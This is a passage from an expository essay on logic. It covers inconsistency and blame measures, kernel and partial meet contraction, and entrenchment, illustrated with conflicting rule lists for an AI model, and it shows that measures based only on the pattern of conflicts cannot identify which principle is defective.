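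Neither ranking is a mistake, since the measures serve different purposes. Straßer (2026), in *Recent Investigations into Inconsistency*, distinguishes two purposes for measuring a whole base: finding the size of the smallest repair and describing the structure of the conflicts. Compare {p, not-p} with {p, not-p, q, "not both p and q"}. Removing p repairs either list, but the longer list has two minimal conflicts instead of one. The same distinction applies to blame, because Mu's measure gives p a score of 1 in both lists, while the number of minimal conflicts involving p rises from 1 to 2. There is reason to use Mu's measure when the aim is to make as few deletions as possible, and to count conflicts when the aim is to find where most of them occur.

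### Should every conflict count equally?

The Shapley share relies on the MinInc axiom, which gives every minimal conflict the same total of 1. Mu, Liu and Jin (2011), in *A general framework for measuring inconsistency through minimal inconsistent sets*, object that this contradicts the lottery intuition that a conflict is milder when it takes more members to produce it. Dividing by size gives each member of a large conflict a smaller share, but the conflict as a whole still counts as much as a blatant contradiction between two principles. They propose a measure made up of several numbers, which reflects both the number and the size of the conflicts, and a family of weighted measures that reduce it to a single number. These are also Shapley values, with their own revised axioms.

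The ranking of principles can depend on whether conflicts of different sizes get the same total blame. Suppose one principle is in two three-way conflicts and another is in one two-way conflict. If each conflict has a total of 1, split equally among its members, the first principle gets 2/3 and the second gets 1/2. If a conflict with m members instead has a total of 1/m, each member gets 1/m², so the first principle gets 2/9 and the second gets 1/4, which reverses the ranking.

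Researchers who divide responsibility for a database query's answer among the facts in the database face the same choice. *Shapley Value Computation in Ontology-Mediated Query Answering* (2024) says that, other things being equal, a good measure should give a fact more responsibility if it appears in smaller minimal sets that yield the answer, and also if it appears in more of them. These two properties don't settle how to compare a fact that appears in many large sets with one that appears in a few small ones. *Shapley Revisited* therefore offers a family of measures that can give more weight to either the size of the sets or their number.

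None of these weights reflects how much is at stake. Besnard (2014), in *Revisiting Postulates for Inconsistency Measures*, grants that one contradiction may be more worrying than another but holds that this has nothing to do with the amount of inconsistency. H's conflict with the rule about side effects counts the same as its conflict with the rule about stock because both are pairs.

### Thirteen tests

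Raddaoui and colleagues also set out thirteen tests for blame measures. All nine measures pass five of them:

- Renaming the variables changes nothing.
- Logically equivalent principles on the same list get the same score.
- Every principle on a consistent list scores 0.
- Every principle in a conflict scores more than 0.
- A free principle scores 0.

A sixth test, which only one of the nine fails, is that adding a free principle leaves the other scores unchanged. The other seven are more demanding:

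- Monotonicity: adding a principle to the list never lowers another principle's score.
- Strict monotonicity: if the addition puts a principle in a new minimal conflict, that principle's score rises.
- Maximality: no principle scores higher than a self-contradictory one.
- Centrality: a principle that belongs to every minimal conflict scores higher than any principle that does not.
- Dominance, in three versions: replacing a principle with a weaker one that it implies does not raise the score. One version covers only certain weaker principles, and another covers only the removal of part of an "and" sentence.

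Centrality settles the honesty example before any calculation. H belongs to every minimal conflict and no R rule does, so a measure that passes this test has to rank H worst. The four measures in the tables all pass it, as does a new measure that the paper proposes. They differ on the other six demanding tests, according to the paper's results:

| Measure | Monotonicity | Strict monotonicity | Maximality | Dominance (all three) |
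|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley share of the conflict count | Passes | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Number of conflicts | Passes | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Mu's responsibility | Fails | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Principles freed by its removal | Fails | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| The new measure | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |

The assistant's rules illustrate several of these failures. If we add the two language rules to the original four, every repair must also remove a language rule, so Mu's score for H falls from 1 to 1/2 because of a dispute unrelated to honesty. H also scores 1 on Mu's measure whether it conflicts with one R rule or three, which violates strict monotonicity. On a list of only H and R1, removing R1 frees both, so R1 scores 2 on the last of the older measures. Adding R2 lowers that score to 1. Nobody could obey a rule such as "greet the user and do not greet the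 user", but its only minimal conflict consists of itself, so it scores 1 by count and 1 by Shapley share, below H's 3 and 3/2.

The table slightly overstates how well Mu's measure does, because the measure passes dominance only if the weaker principle is not already on the list. Suppose a list contains "reply in English and sign every message", "reply in English" and "do not reply in English". The first principle scores 1/2, because a repair that removes it must also remove "reply in English". If we weaken it to "reply in English", it merges with the principle already on the list, which then scores 1.

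For a principle α in a base of n principles, the new measure counts the groups of other principles that have some consistent part conflicting with α, then divides by 2^n, the number of subsets of the whole base. For H, the other principles are the three R rules, which are consistent with one another. Each of their seven non-empty groups conflicts with H, so H scores 7/16. For R1, only the four groups that contain H count, so R1 scores 4/16. On the list where the older measures disagreed, each language rule scores 1/4 and each leaflet rule 1/8, the same ranking as the Shapley share.

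Passing all thirteen tests is an advantage, but Raddaoui and colleagues admit that such tests rest largely on intuition and are ultimately hard to justify. The tests also don't determine how large the scores should be, because they only compare scores with one another or with zero. Squaring every score produces another measure that passes them all, but it raises H's blame from 1.75 times R1's to about three times R1's.

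### When a weaker principle gets more blame

The failure of dominance matters most for someone trying to repair a list. Raddaoui and colleagues demonstrate it with six sentences: "p and q and r and s and t", not-p, "p or not-q", "p or not-r", "p or not-s", and "p or not-t". Here is a version with rules for an assistant:

- **A**: log the chat, and offer a refund, a discount, an upgrade and a callback.
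- **N**: do not log the chat.
- Four conditional rules: offer a refund only if you log the chat, and likewise for a discount, an upgrade and a callback.

The only minimal conflict is {A,N}, because A requires logging and N forbids it. The conditional rules are free, since A meets their condition. A's Shapley share is 1/2.

Now an editor deletes "log the chat" from A, leaving a weaker rule B, "offer a refund, a discount, an upgrade and a callback". B and N are compatible on their own. But B requires a refund, the refund rule then requires logging, and N forbids logging, so these three rules form a minimal conflict. The discount, upgrade and callback rules create three more conflicts in the same way. B therefore belongs to four conflicts of three members each, and its blame is 4 × 1/3 = 4/3. Deleting the words that clashed with N has raised the rule's blame from 1/2 to 4/3.

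This contradicts two claims in Hunter and Konieczny's 2010 paper. One is that the conflict count for a whole base satisfies dominance, but here the count rises from 1 to 4 when a weaker rule replaces a stronger one. In their proof, they take a minimal conflict containing the weaker sentence, replace that sentence with the stronger one, and assume that the result is still minimal. But when A replaces B in the conflict with N and the refund rule, the refund rule becomes unnecessary, because A and N already conflict. All four trios reduce to the same pair, {A,N}.

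The other claim is that if two sentences are on the same list and one implies the other, the stronger sentence has at least as high a Shapley value. A list containing both A and B is a counterexample, because A implies B but still gets 1/2, while B gets 4/3. The argument for the claim is sound when the underlying measure satisfies dominance, as the drastic measure does. If the Shapley value divides the drastic measure instead, replacing A with B lowers the blame from 1/2 for A to 7/15 for B. However, this version of the Shapley value fails monotonicity. In a list with one conflict between two principles, each gets 1/2, but adding an unrelated conflict of the same size lowers both to 1/4.

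Errors about dominance are easy to make. Raddaoui and colleagues state in a proposition that another of their measures satisfies dominance, and then give an example in which it does not.

The chat rules are a problem for Hunter and Konieczny's proposal to weaken the most blamed sentences first, because changes in blame are a poor guide to whether a repair has helped. An editor who accepted only changes that lowered a rule's Shapley share would refuse to replace A with B. Yet in one sense the replacement can do no harm. Any situation that satisfies A also satisfies B, so the assistant can still follow every group of rules it could follow before, with B in place of A. The new minimal conflicts were already inconsistent with A in place of B, but they weren't minimal because they contained the more direct clash between A and N. For repair by weakening, it is safer to check which groups have become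 consistent, or to use a measure that passes dominance. The new measure falls slightly, from 16/64 for A to 15/64 for B, because one group, N by itself, no longer conflicts with the rule.

Besnard questions whether dominance is desirable. In Besnard's example, a base asserts all twenty-six statements a to z, and we add either not-a or the weaker sentence "not-a, or else none of b to z". Adding not-a contradicts one statement, while adding the weaker sentence contradicts either one or twenty-five, which Besnard thinks we could reasonably call worse. But an "or" sentence needs only one of its halves to be true, so we can also judge it by the milder half. The measure based on the share of variables marked "both" does this, and gives 1/26 whichever sentence we add. The example shows that dominance is open to dispute, but it does not justify the extra conflicts in the chat rules, which come from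 counting only minimal groups.

### Recovering the total from the shares

Shapley values are attractive partly because they add up to the inconsistency of the whole base. Straßer, Raddaoui and Jabbour (2025) prove in *Decomposing Inconsistencies* that two other kinds of blame also let us recover the total if we combine the individual numbers in the right way.

One blame measure is the drop in the total when a principle is removed. For the conflict count in the honesty example, these drops add up to 6, although the total is 3. Building the list one principle at a time, and recording how much each addition changes the total, fixes this. In the order R1, R2, R3, H, the contributions are 0, 0, 0 and 3. In the order H, R1, R2, R3, they are 0, 1, 1 and 1. The sum is 3 either way, and the paper proves that this method works for every measure of a whole base. The method requires the contributions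 in the shorter lists, so the four drops from the full list are not enough.

The other is the Banzhaf value, which John Banzhaf introduced in 1965 in a study of weighted voting. It averages a principle's contribution over all groups of the other principles, giving each group equal weight, whereas the Shapley value gives equal weight to each order of joining. With the drastic measure, adding H makes seven of the eight groups of R rules inconsistent (all but the empty one), so its Banzhaf value is 7/8. Adding R1 makes a consistent group inconsistent only when the group is {H}, so R1 gets 1/8, as do R2 and R3. The four values add up to 5/4, although the drastic measure of the list is 1.

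To correct this, *Decomposing Inconsistencies* first works back from the Banzhaf values to the simple drops. Multiplying H's value by the number of groups gives 7/8 × 8 = 7, the sum of H's contributions to all the lists that contain it. H contributes 1 to six of the shorter lists and 0 to the seventh, so it contributes 1 to the full list. Doing the same for every principle and every shorter list gives the numbers needed for the one-at-a-time sum, which comes to 1. The total can therefore be recovered from the Banzhaf values as well as from the Shapley values, though it is more convenient with the Shapley values because they only need to be added.

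The paper also covers the reverse problem of combining blame scores into a total that can be divided to get the same scores back. With Banzhaf values and the matching kind of sum, this works for every blame measure. With Shapley values and plain addition, the paper proves it for a narrower class, which includes the Shapley share of the conflict count. The paper also puts in this class the measure that gives 1 to every principle in a conflict and 0 to the rest, but the honesty example shows that this measure does not belong. Its scores in that example add up to 4, the number of rules in conflict. Shapley's rule divides that total into 9/4 for H and 7/12 for each R rule, instead of 1 each, because adding H can bring several rules into conflict at once.

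## How does kernel contraction choose what to give up?

A blame measure scores the principles on a list but doesn't change the list. Methods for removing principles come from belief revision, a branch of logic that took shape in the mid-1980s. One of its basic operations is contraction, which gives up a sentence by removing enough of the base (here, the list of principles) that the rest no longer implies it.

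Suppose a company has three rules for an assistant that handles complaints:

- refund the customer (p)
- refund the customer or tell a manager (p or q)
- if you refund the customer, tell a manager (p implies q)

Together they require the assistant to tell a manager (q). The managers are tired of hearing about refunds, so the company wants rules that no longer require this. But "tell a manager" is not itself a rule on the list, so the company can't simply delete it.

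### Cutting every kernel

*Kernel contraction* (Hansson, 1994) starts from the kernels of the unwanted sentence, which are the minimal subsets of the base that imply it. Here q has two kernels: {p, "p implies q"} and {"p or q", "p implies q"}. The second implies q because the assistant must tell a manager both if it refunds the customer (by "p implies q") and if it doesn't (by "p or q").

Kernel contraction removes exactly what an incision function picks. The function must pick at least one member of every non-empty kernel and nothing outside the kernels. (Only a logical truth has an empty kernel, and no removal can stop a list from implying a logical truth.)

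Since "p implies q" belongs to both kernels, removing it is enough. The company could instead keep it and remove p and "p or q". It could also remove both p and "p implies q", leaving only "p or q". All three are legitimate incisions.

Hansson proved that an operation on a base is a kernel contraction exactly when it meets four conditions:

- Success: what remains does not imply the unwanted sentence, unless that sentence is a logical truth.
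- Inclusion: the operation adds nothing to the base.
- Core-retainment: every removed principle helped to imply the unwanted sentence somewhere. That is, some part of the base does not imply the sentence but would do so with the principle added.
- Uniformity: if exactly the same parts of the base imply two sentences, then giving up either one removes the same principles.

Uniformity is the least obvious of these. Suppose the rules are "give a refund or a voucher" and "give a refund if and only if you give a voucher". Neither rule alone requires a refund, and neither alone requires a voucher, but together they require both. Under uniformity, a company that wants to stop requiring refunds must give up the same rule or rules as one that wants to stop requiring vouchers.

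Fermé, Saez and Sanz (2003), in *Multiple Kernel Contraction*, prove a more general version of the theorem, and their argument shows why the four conditions are enough:

1. Take any operation that meets the conditions, and treat whatever it removes as the incision.
2. If the incision missed a non-empty kernel, that kernel would remain in full and still imply the unwanted sentence. Success rules this out.
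3. By core-retainment, each removed principle completes some part of the base that then implies the sentence. The smallest piece of that part that still implies the sentence must contain the principle, so the principle belongs to a kernel.
4. By uniformity, sentences with the same kernels lead to the same removals, so the incision depends only on the kernels. By inclusion, the operation does nothing except remove.

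The conditions require removing at least one belief from every kernel but don't specify which. *Kernel Contraction and Base Dependence* (Oveisi, Delgrande and colleagues, 2017) treats this as a normal feature of belief change, since different intelligent agents could respond differently to the same situation.

### Giving up a contradiction

A set of sentences is inconsistent exactly when it implies a contradiction, so the kernels of a contradiction are the minimal conflicts. Contracting by a contradiction therefore makes an inconsistent base consistent. Hansson introduced this operation in 1991 as consolidation. Uniformity no longer matters, because the contradiction is the only thing to give up, and success now requires that the result be consistent.

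Consolidation works only on a base, a list that hasn't been expanded to include all its logical consequences. Adding them first would turn every inconsistent list into the same set, because a contradiction implies every statement. Oveisi and colleagues compare {p, not-p, q} with {p, not-p, not-q}. Both imply everything, but removing p leaves {not-p, q} from the first and {not-p, not-q} from the second.

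In the honesty example, the kernels are {H,R1}, {H,R2} and {H,R3}. An incision can remove H, the ban on deception, along with any selection of the R rules, including none, which gives eight possibilities. The only other incision removes R1, R2 and R3 and keeps H. Eight of the nine permitted results therefore lack H. Unlike a minimal correction set, an incision may remove more than necessary. For example, it may remove both H and R1, even though R1 conflicts with nothing once H is gone.

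The incision can change completely if we ask for something more specific than consistency. Fermé and colleagues study package contraction, which gives up several sentences at once, so that what remains implies none of them. Its kernels are the minimal subsets of the base that imply at least one of the sentences. Suppose a regulator insists that the assistant's rules must not require any of the three false statements. R1, R2 and R3 each require one of them, and H requires none, so the kernels are {R1}, {R2} and {R3}. The only possible incision removes all three rules and keeps H.

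But a sales director could insist that the rules must not forbid any of the three statements. Then the only kernel is {H}, so H must be given up. The method works equally well for either request. The regulator and the sales director each decided about deception before using it.

### Choosing what to keep

Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published an older method, partial meet contraction, in 1985. It starts with the remainders, which are the largest parts of the base that do not imply the unwanted sentence. A selection function picks one or more of the best remainders, and the result is what they all share. When the unwanted sentence is a contradiction, the remainders are the maximal consistent subsets.

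For the refund rules, the remainders are {p, "p or q"} and {"p implies q"}. Partial meet contraction leaves one of these if it selects only that one, and nothing if it selects both, since they share no members. It therefore never leaves exactly {"p or q"}, although kernel contraction can. *Towards a Semantic Construction for Belief Base Contraction* (Ribeiro, 2023) makes the same point with these three sentences and an unrelated fourth.

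Partial meet contraction differs from kernel contraction only in replacing core-retainment with a stronger condition called relevance. Core-retainment allows p to be removed if some part of the original base, such as {"p implies q"}, does not imply q alone but does once p is added. Relevance also requires that part to include everything that remains after the contraction. If only "p or q" remains, no part qualifies, because adding p to {"p or q"} does not yield q, and {"p or q", "p implies q"} already implies q without p. Relevance therefore rules out removing p, which was unnecessary once "p implies q" had been removed.

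Kernel contraction can also remove "p or q" while keeping p. If the assistant must refund the customer, it must also "refund the customer or tell a manager", so deleting the "or" rule doesn't change what it has to do. The relative closure condition prevents this by requiring any member of the original base to stay if what remains implies it. A kernel contraction that meets this condition is called smooth.

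| Rules left | Kernel contraction | Smooth kernel contraction | Partial meet contraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| p, "p or q" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "p implies q" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "p or q" | Yes | Yes | No |
| p | Yes | No | No |
| None | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Logicians disagree about whether the extra freedom is a defect. Ribeiro counts a contraction of a base as rational only if it satisfies relevance. Booth, Meyer and colleagues (2011), in *On the Link between Partial Meet, Kernel, and Infra Contraction*, are more inclined to accept the freedom. They prove that the results of kernel contraction are exactly the sets that contain everything the remainders all share and are themselves contained in some single remainder. {"p or q"} qualifies because the remainders share nothing and it is contained in the remainder {p, "p or q"}. For a restricted logic of simple if-then rules, they argue that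 if the smallest of these sets is acceptable, a larger one should be too, provided it adds nothing irrelevant.

Relevance seems the better standard for a list of principles. A company might have good reasons to drop "refund the customer" along with the rule about telling managers, but those would be reasons against refunds, which the company should defend separately. The dispute matters only for bases, because the two methods coincide on sets that already contain all their consequences.

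Partial meet contraction is no better for choosing between H and its rivals. The remainders are {H} and {R1,R2,R3}, so the possible results are {H}, {R1,R2,R3} and the empty list. If a company cannot decide which remainder is better and so selects both, it ends up with no rules.

### Entrenchment

Incision functions and selection functions both need a basis for choosing, usually a ranking of beliefs called entrenchment, which Gärdenfors proposed in the 1980s. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006), people who have to give something up should give up the beliefs with the least explanatory power and informational value. For example, a scientist should normally give up a report of a single measurement before a law of nature.

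Gärdenfors set five conditions on the ranking:

- If q ranks at least as high as p, and r at least as high as q, then r ranks at least as high as p.
- If p implies q, then q ranks at least as high as p. Nobody can give up q while still holding p.
- "p and q" ranks at least as high as one of its two parts. Giving up the whole means giving up at least one part.
- If the beliefs are consistent, the sentences that the person does not believe are exactly those at the bottom.
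- Only logical truths rank at the top.

The first three conditions make any two sentences p and q comparable. The conjunction "p and q" implies both p and q, so each ranks at least as high as the conjunction. The conjunction also ranks at least as high as one of the two. If that one is p, then q ranks at least as high as p, because q ranks at least as high as the conjunction. If it is q, then p ranks at least as high as q by the same reasoning.

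These conditions do constrain the rank of H, which joins bans on three kinds of deception. H implies each ban, so it cannot rank above any of them, and it must rank at least as high as one of them. It therefore ranks level with the least entrenched of the three, and the same reasoning applies to any principle that combines several others.

The five conditions do not settle whether H ranks above R1, R2 and R3. None of the four rules implies another, so H could rank above all three R rules or below them. Gärdenfors's informal idea might help, since H is general, like a law of nature, and each R rule covers one kind of conversation. But "do whatever the sales department asks" is general too. Explanatory power is a reason to keep a scientific law because scientific laws are meant to explain, and it is not obvious what the corresponding virtue of a moral rule would be.

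The theory's founders had rules in mind as well as beliefs. Alchourrón and Makinson had worked on changes in legal codes, and the 1985 model grew partly out of attempts to formalize changes in norms, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. In the encyclopedia's comparison, deciding which of several conflicting norms to ignore in a situation is like choosing which sentences to remove in a contraction. Researchers who apply the model to norms have still had to modify it extensively. For example, Governatori and Rotolo added an explicit representation of time in 2010 to handle retroactive laws.

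A ranking is also easy to produce after the fact. Ribeiro and Thimm (2021) prove in *Consolidation via Tacit Culpability Measures* that every kernel consolidation can be obtained from some preference relation. Two ranks are enough, a lower one for the removed principles and a higher one for the rest. Each minimal conflict has at least one removed member, so removing its lowest-ranked members reproduces the original result. A company that deleted H and R1 arbitrarily could therefore claim that it was following its priorities. A ranking supports a removal only if there are reasons for the ranking that do not depend on the removal.

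Ribeiro calls the incision function an "extra-logical device", meaning it brings in preferences that logic does not supply. Ribeiro and Thimm say it is unclear where these preferences come from or how to construct them.

### Letting blame make the cut

One proposal is to use blame scores. A principle with more blame is treated as less reliable, and so as less entrenched. Contraction removes the highest-scoring member of every minimal conflict, or all the members that tie for the highest score. The scores have to meet only two conditions: every principle on a consistent list scores 0, and every principle in a minimal conflict scores more than 0.

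All four blame measures compared earlier rank H worst in the honesty example. With any of them, the method removes H and keeps the three rules that require the assistant to lie.

Ribeiro and Thimm also consider a measure that gives 1 to every principle in a conflict and 0 to the rest. All four rules then tie, so the assistant gives up all four. Contraction with this measure always keeps only the free principles.

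Ties are a problem for better measures too. The three rules about the side-effects leaflet have equal Shapley shares, so the method removes all three, although removing any one would be enough. The same thing happens whenever a list contains one isolated conflict.

The order in which rules are added can also matter. Semi-revision, another operation that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, adds a new sentence to a base and then consolidates the base, which may remove the new sentence. Suppose the assistant starts with H alone and the company adds R1. The two have equal blame, so both are removed. R2 and R3, added later, stay because H is no longer there to conflict with them. If the company instead adds all three R rules at once, only H is removed and R1 stays.

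### Deleting a rule that the others still imply

Ribeiro and Thimm found a different fault in the older measures, which is that they can violate relative closure. Here is a version of their example with rules for handling a chat:

| Rule | Number of conflicts | Shapley share |
|---|---|---|
| Log the chat | 3 | 3/2 |
| Log the chat or email a copy | 2 | 5/6 |
| Log the chat or do not email a copy | 2 | 5/6 |
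| Email a copy and do not log the chat | 3 | 3/2 |
| Do not log the chat and do not email a copy | 3 | 3/2 |
| Alert a manager and do not log the chat | 3 | 4/3 |
| Do not alert a manager | 1 | 1/2 |

There are eight minimal conflicts, seven pairs and one trio. With either measure, the method removes "log the chat" and the three rules that forbid logging. It keeps the two "or" rules and the rule against alerting a manager. But the "or" rules together still require the assistant to log the chat, whether or not it emails a copy, so deleting "log the chat" doesn't change what the assistant must do.

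Ribeiro and Thimm trace the fault to these measures counting only the conflicts in which a rule itself appears. The trio consists of the two "or" rules and "alert a manager and do not log the chat". It is inconsistent because the "or" rules imply "log the chat", which is not itself in the trio. They call the role of "log the chat" an implicit contribution to the inconsistency, and add a "tacit" score to the original score to account for such contributions.

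Rules that help to imply a heavily blamed rule receive a tacit score. To get a rule's reference point, the method takes the highest score in each conflict that the rule belongs to, then uses the smallest of these. With the conflict count, the reference point is 3 for both "or" rules and for "log the chat". Each "or" rule scores 2, which is 2/3 of its reference point, while "log the chat" scores 3, which equals its reference point. Multiplying the gap of 1/3 by the "or" rule's reference point of 3 gives a tacit score of 1, so each "or" rule rises from 2 to 3. The procedure repeats until no score changes, and this example needs no further rounds.

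With the tacit scores, relative closure now holds, but only because the method removes the two "or" rules as well. All three members of the trio score 3, so they are deleted together. Of the seven rules, only "do not alert a manager" remains. Starting from Shapley shares gives the same result. Yet deleting just the three rules that forbid logging would restore consistency, satisfy relative closure and keep four rules, including "log the chat".

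Ribeiro and Thimm call the scores that this procedure settles on stable tacit culpability measures. They prove that a culpability measure produces a smooth consolidation exactly when it is of this kind, and that every smooth consolidation comes from some such measure. With such a measure, the result of blame-guided removal is consistent, contains only principles from the original list, and satisfies core-retainment and relative closure.

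These theorems do not favor one smooth repair over another. In the honesty example, the R rules do not imply H or one another, so the tacit scores change nothing and H is still removed. But scores of 1 for H and 2 for each R rule also meet the two conditions on a culpability measure. With these scores, R1, R2 and R3 are removed instead. That repair is also smooth, so by the third theorem these scores form a stable tacit measure too. All nine permitted cuts in this example are smooth. H is removed because the original scores start from the number of conflicts, a choice the rationality conditions do not require.

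Ribeiro and Thimm describe a culpability measure as a way to reveal an agent's preferences. That description fits only if the agent trusts a principle less when it conflicts with more of the others. A company that cares most about honesty has a different preference, which counting conflicts would not reveal.

### Suspending instead of deleting

Recent work changes what happens to a principle after it is given up. In *But Not Because You Said So!*, Bayerkuhnlein, Özçep and Wolter (2026) study agents that accept an observation only if they can explain it. When existing beliefs block every available explanation, the agent suspends some of those beliefs. It no longer holds them firmly but keeps them as hypotheses that it can return to later.

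For Bayerkuhnlein and colleagues, kernels are the smallest groups of beliefs that block every explanation. One of their examples could describe an observer who sees a light on in an office. The clerk's presence would explain the light, but the observer firmly believes that the office is closed and that the clerk is never there when it is closed. These two beliefs form the only kernel. The observer can suspend either belief or both. Bayerkuhnlein and colleagues allow all three options and leave the choice to the incision function, as Hansson did.

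A company could treat H the same way, suspending it but keeping it on file for review. This would make it easier to reverse the decision if removing H was a mistake, but the assistant would keep telling patients that the treatment has no side effects until someone reviewed H.

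## Can the pattern of conflicts show which principle is defective?

Every blame measure compared so far ranks H, the ban on deception, as the worst of the assistant's four rules, and contraction guided by those measures removes it. No formula can reliably use the same conflicts to pick out the three bad rules instead, and the proof is short. Before giving it, we consider what can be wrong when principles conflict, since an unjustified principle is only one possibility.

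### Four faults behind the same clash

R3, which has the assistant tell patients that a treatment has no side effects, is unjustified, and the remedy is to delete it.

Other principles are sound but lack an exception. Suppose a list contains "never state a falsehood" and "play any character the user chooses", and a user wants the assistant to play a murder suspect with a false alibi. Nobody is fooled, so the rule about falsehoods needs an exception for fiction, and neither rule needs to be deleted.

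The fault can also lie in the translation from English into logic. "The assistant may decline to discuss politics" gives permission. If someone translates it as "the assistant declines to discuss politics", it contradicts a rule to answer questions about elections, even though an assistant that answers them breaks neither of the original rules. *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem for OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave. The Spec relies on the differences between "may", "should" and "must", and on defaults and exceptions, which formal languages tend to lose. Its examples and guidance on trade-offs also resolve many apparent conflicts between rules read in isolation.

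Finally, two sound principles may conflict because nobody has specified which takes priority. Xie and colleagues give an example from the Model Spec. When a user asks for a change to some text, the assistant should leave the rest alone. Code that is meant to run should normally have no syntax errors. Suppose a user submits code containing a syntax error, asks for explanatory comments, and wants only the code back. The assistant must either change something the user did not ask it to change or return code that will not run. The Model Spec ranks its sections by authority, which settles many other conflicts, but these two principles have the same rank. Stating which one comes first, or adding an exception to either, would resolve the conflict.

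Each of the four cases has one minimal conflict with two members, and both members have a Shapley value of 1/2. Contraction would remove at least one principle in every case, although only R3 should be removed. When the translation is wrong or a priority is missing, there may be no defective principle.

### Two lists with one pattern

Now suppose that every conflict does come from an unjustified principle. Another company gives its assistant these rules:

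- **U**: never say anything that upsets a user.
- **T1**: give patients their test results when they ask.
- **T2**: warn users who are in danger.
- **T3**: correct users who have the wrong dosage.

A patient with a serious but treatable illness asks for a test result, a hiker is heading for a flooded path, and a parent is about to give a child too much medicine. All three would be upset to hear the truth. Let s mean "the assistant gives the patient the result", t mean "the assistant warns the hiker", and v mean "the assistant corrects the parent". T1 requires s, T2 requires t and T3 requires v, while U requires not-s, not-t and not-v, so the minimal conflicts are {U,T1}, {U,T2} and {U,T3}.

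This time we assume that U, the rule with three conflicts, is bad and the other three rules are sound. An assistant that obeyed U would let the child take an overdose.

De Bona, Grant and colleagues, in *Classifying Inconsistency Measures Using Graphs* (2019), define the pattern of conflicts precisely as an inconsistency graph. The graph has a point for each principle and a point for each minimal conflict, and a line joins each principle to every conflict it belongs to. The graphs for the two assistants have the same shape, with one principle joined to all three conflicts and each of the others joined to just one.

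1. Match H with U, and R1, R2 and R3 with T1, T2 and T3. The minimal conflicts then match as well.
2. A measure that depends only on the pattern must therefore give H the same score as U, and each R rule the same score as its matching T rule.
3. To rank the bad rules worst in both lists, the measure would have to score R1 above H, and U above T1. By step 2, the scores of U and T1 are those of H and R1, so it would also have to score H above R1. This is impossible.

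Any such measure is therefore wrong about at least one of the two lists, and a measure that scores all the rules equally fails on both.

The result covers the four older measures compared earlier and the newer one that passes all thirteen tests. The newer measure counts a group for H exactly when the group contains the rest of some minimal conflict that includes H, so the pattern determines its score too. All five measures are right about U and wrong about H. Reversing their rankings, so that more conflicts meant less blame, would shift blame away from H but also away from U.

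Choosing at random doesn't help either. If a method blames H with probability x and the R rules otherwise, it must blame U with probability x and the T rules otherwise. It is right about the honesty example with probability 1 − x and about its twin with probability x, so its average success rate is 1/2 for any x.

We could also collect patterns from many situations. R1 no longer conflicts with H on a day when stock is low, just as T1 no longer conflicts with U when a test result is good news. For any series of situations facing one assistant, we can describe a matching series for the other.

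Hunter and Konieczny give an example with the same pattern, using letters with no assigned meaning: a, "not-a and b", "not-a and c", and "not-a and d". The Shapley shares are 3/2 for a and 1/2 for each of the others, as in the honesty example. Nobody could say whether a is the false one without knowing what it means. Yet Hunter and Konieczny propose weakening the sentences with the highest values first, and call them "clearly the more problematic ones". That is true of both H and U if the aim is to restore consistency with few changes. Ribeiro and Thimm treat a high score as a sign of unreliability, which would be correct for U but not for H.

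### Measures that look inside the principles

Some measures use more information than the pattern of conflicts. One is the share of variables marked "both", which depends on what each sentence says about each variable. Another, one of the nine that Raddaoui and colleagues compare, uses a principle's prime implicates (the strongest simple "or" sentences it implies) to find conflicts that may not appear in the pattern.

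The proof also covers these measures. In symbols, the honesty example is the list "not-p and not-q and not-r", p, q, r, and its twin is the list "not-s and not-t and not-v", s, t, v. Replacing p with s, q with t and r with v turns the first list into the second. Any measure that is unaffected by renaming variables, as all nine are, must therefore give the two lists the same scores, so step 3 applies as before.

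Dropping that requirement would be a mistake. The choice of letters is arbitrary, so a measure that scored H differently because someone wrote s instead of p would be useless.

A different definition of a conflict would not avoid the problem either. In *Germane Conflicts* (2025), De Bona and Hunter argue that minimal conflicts can miss groups of sentences that matter to an inconsistency, and they study several broader definitions. But they require, as a basic condition, that a conflict remain a conflict when we rename its letters, and the broader definitions meet this condition.

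A more expressive logic would not help either. We could write H as "for every statement and every user, if the statement would deceive the user, do not make it", and add the fact that each of the three statements would deceive someone. Replacing "deceive" with "upset" gives U and its facts, so a method that treats these words only as labels still cannot distinguish the two rules.

A person or a language model that reads the rules in English can choose H over U, but only by relying on knowledge about deception and distress, which the conflicts themselves don't supply. Xie and colleagues also have a model read the rules in English, but they do it to detect inconsistencies.

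### How rewording moves the blame

The blame each principle receives depends on how the author has divided the principles, because the minimal conflicts do. Suppose the company merges R1, R2 and R3 into one rule that requires all three lies. The assistant has the same instructions, but H now belongs to one conflict instead of three. H's Shapley share of the conflict count falls from 3/2 to 1/2, the same as the merged rule's.

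Suppose the company instead keeps the three rules and adds a paraphrase of R1, "tell shoppers that few items remain". The paraphrase requires nothing new, but H now belongs to four conflicts, so its blame rises to 4 × 1/2 = 2.

The table also shows two ways of rewording H, and what happens when the Shapley value divides the share of variables marked "both".

| Wording | H, conflict count | R rules, conflict count | H, share of variables | R rules, share of variables |
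|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four rules as written | 3/2 | 1/2 each | 1/2 | 1/6 each |
| R1, R2 and R3 merged | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Paraphrase of R1 added | 2 | 1/2 each | 5/9 | 1/18 for each version of R1, 1/6 each for R2 and R3 |
| H split into three bans | 1/2 each | 1/2 each | 1/6 each | 1/6 each |
| H stated in four ways | 3/2 each | 2 each | 1/20 each | 4/15 each |

The total share of variables is 1 in every row, but the way the Shapley value divides that total still depends on the wording.

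The last row reverses the original ranking. With four versions of the ban on deception, each R rule has four conflicts and each version of the ban has three. Mu's measure reverses the ranking too. The minimal correction sets are now the set of four bans and the set of three R rules, so each ban scores 1/4 and each R rule scores 1/3. A company could therefore shift blame away from honesty by repeating the ban, or onto honesty by spelling out its sales rules in more detail, without making any rule better or worse.

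The tests for blame measures allow this, and one of them, strict monotonicity, requires it. The paraphrase of R1 puts H in a new minimal conflict, so H's score must rise. The measure that passes every test raises it from 14/32 to 15/32.

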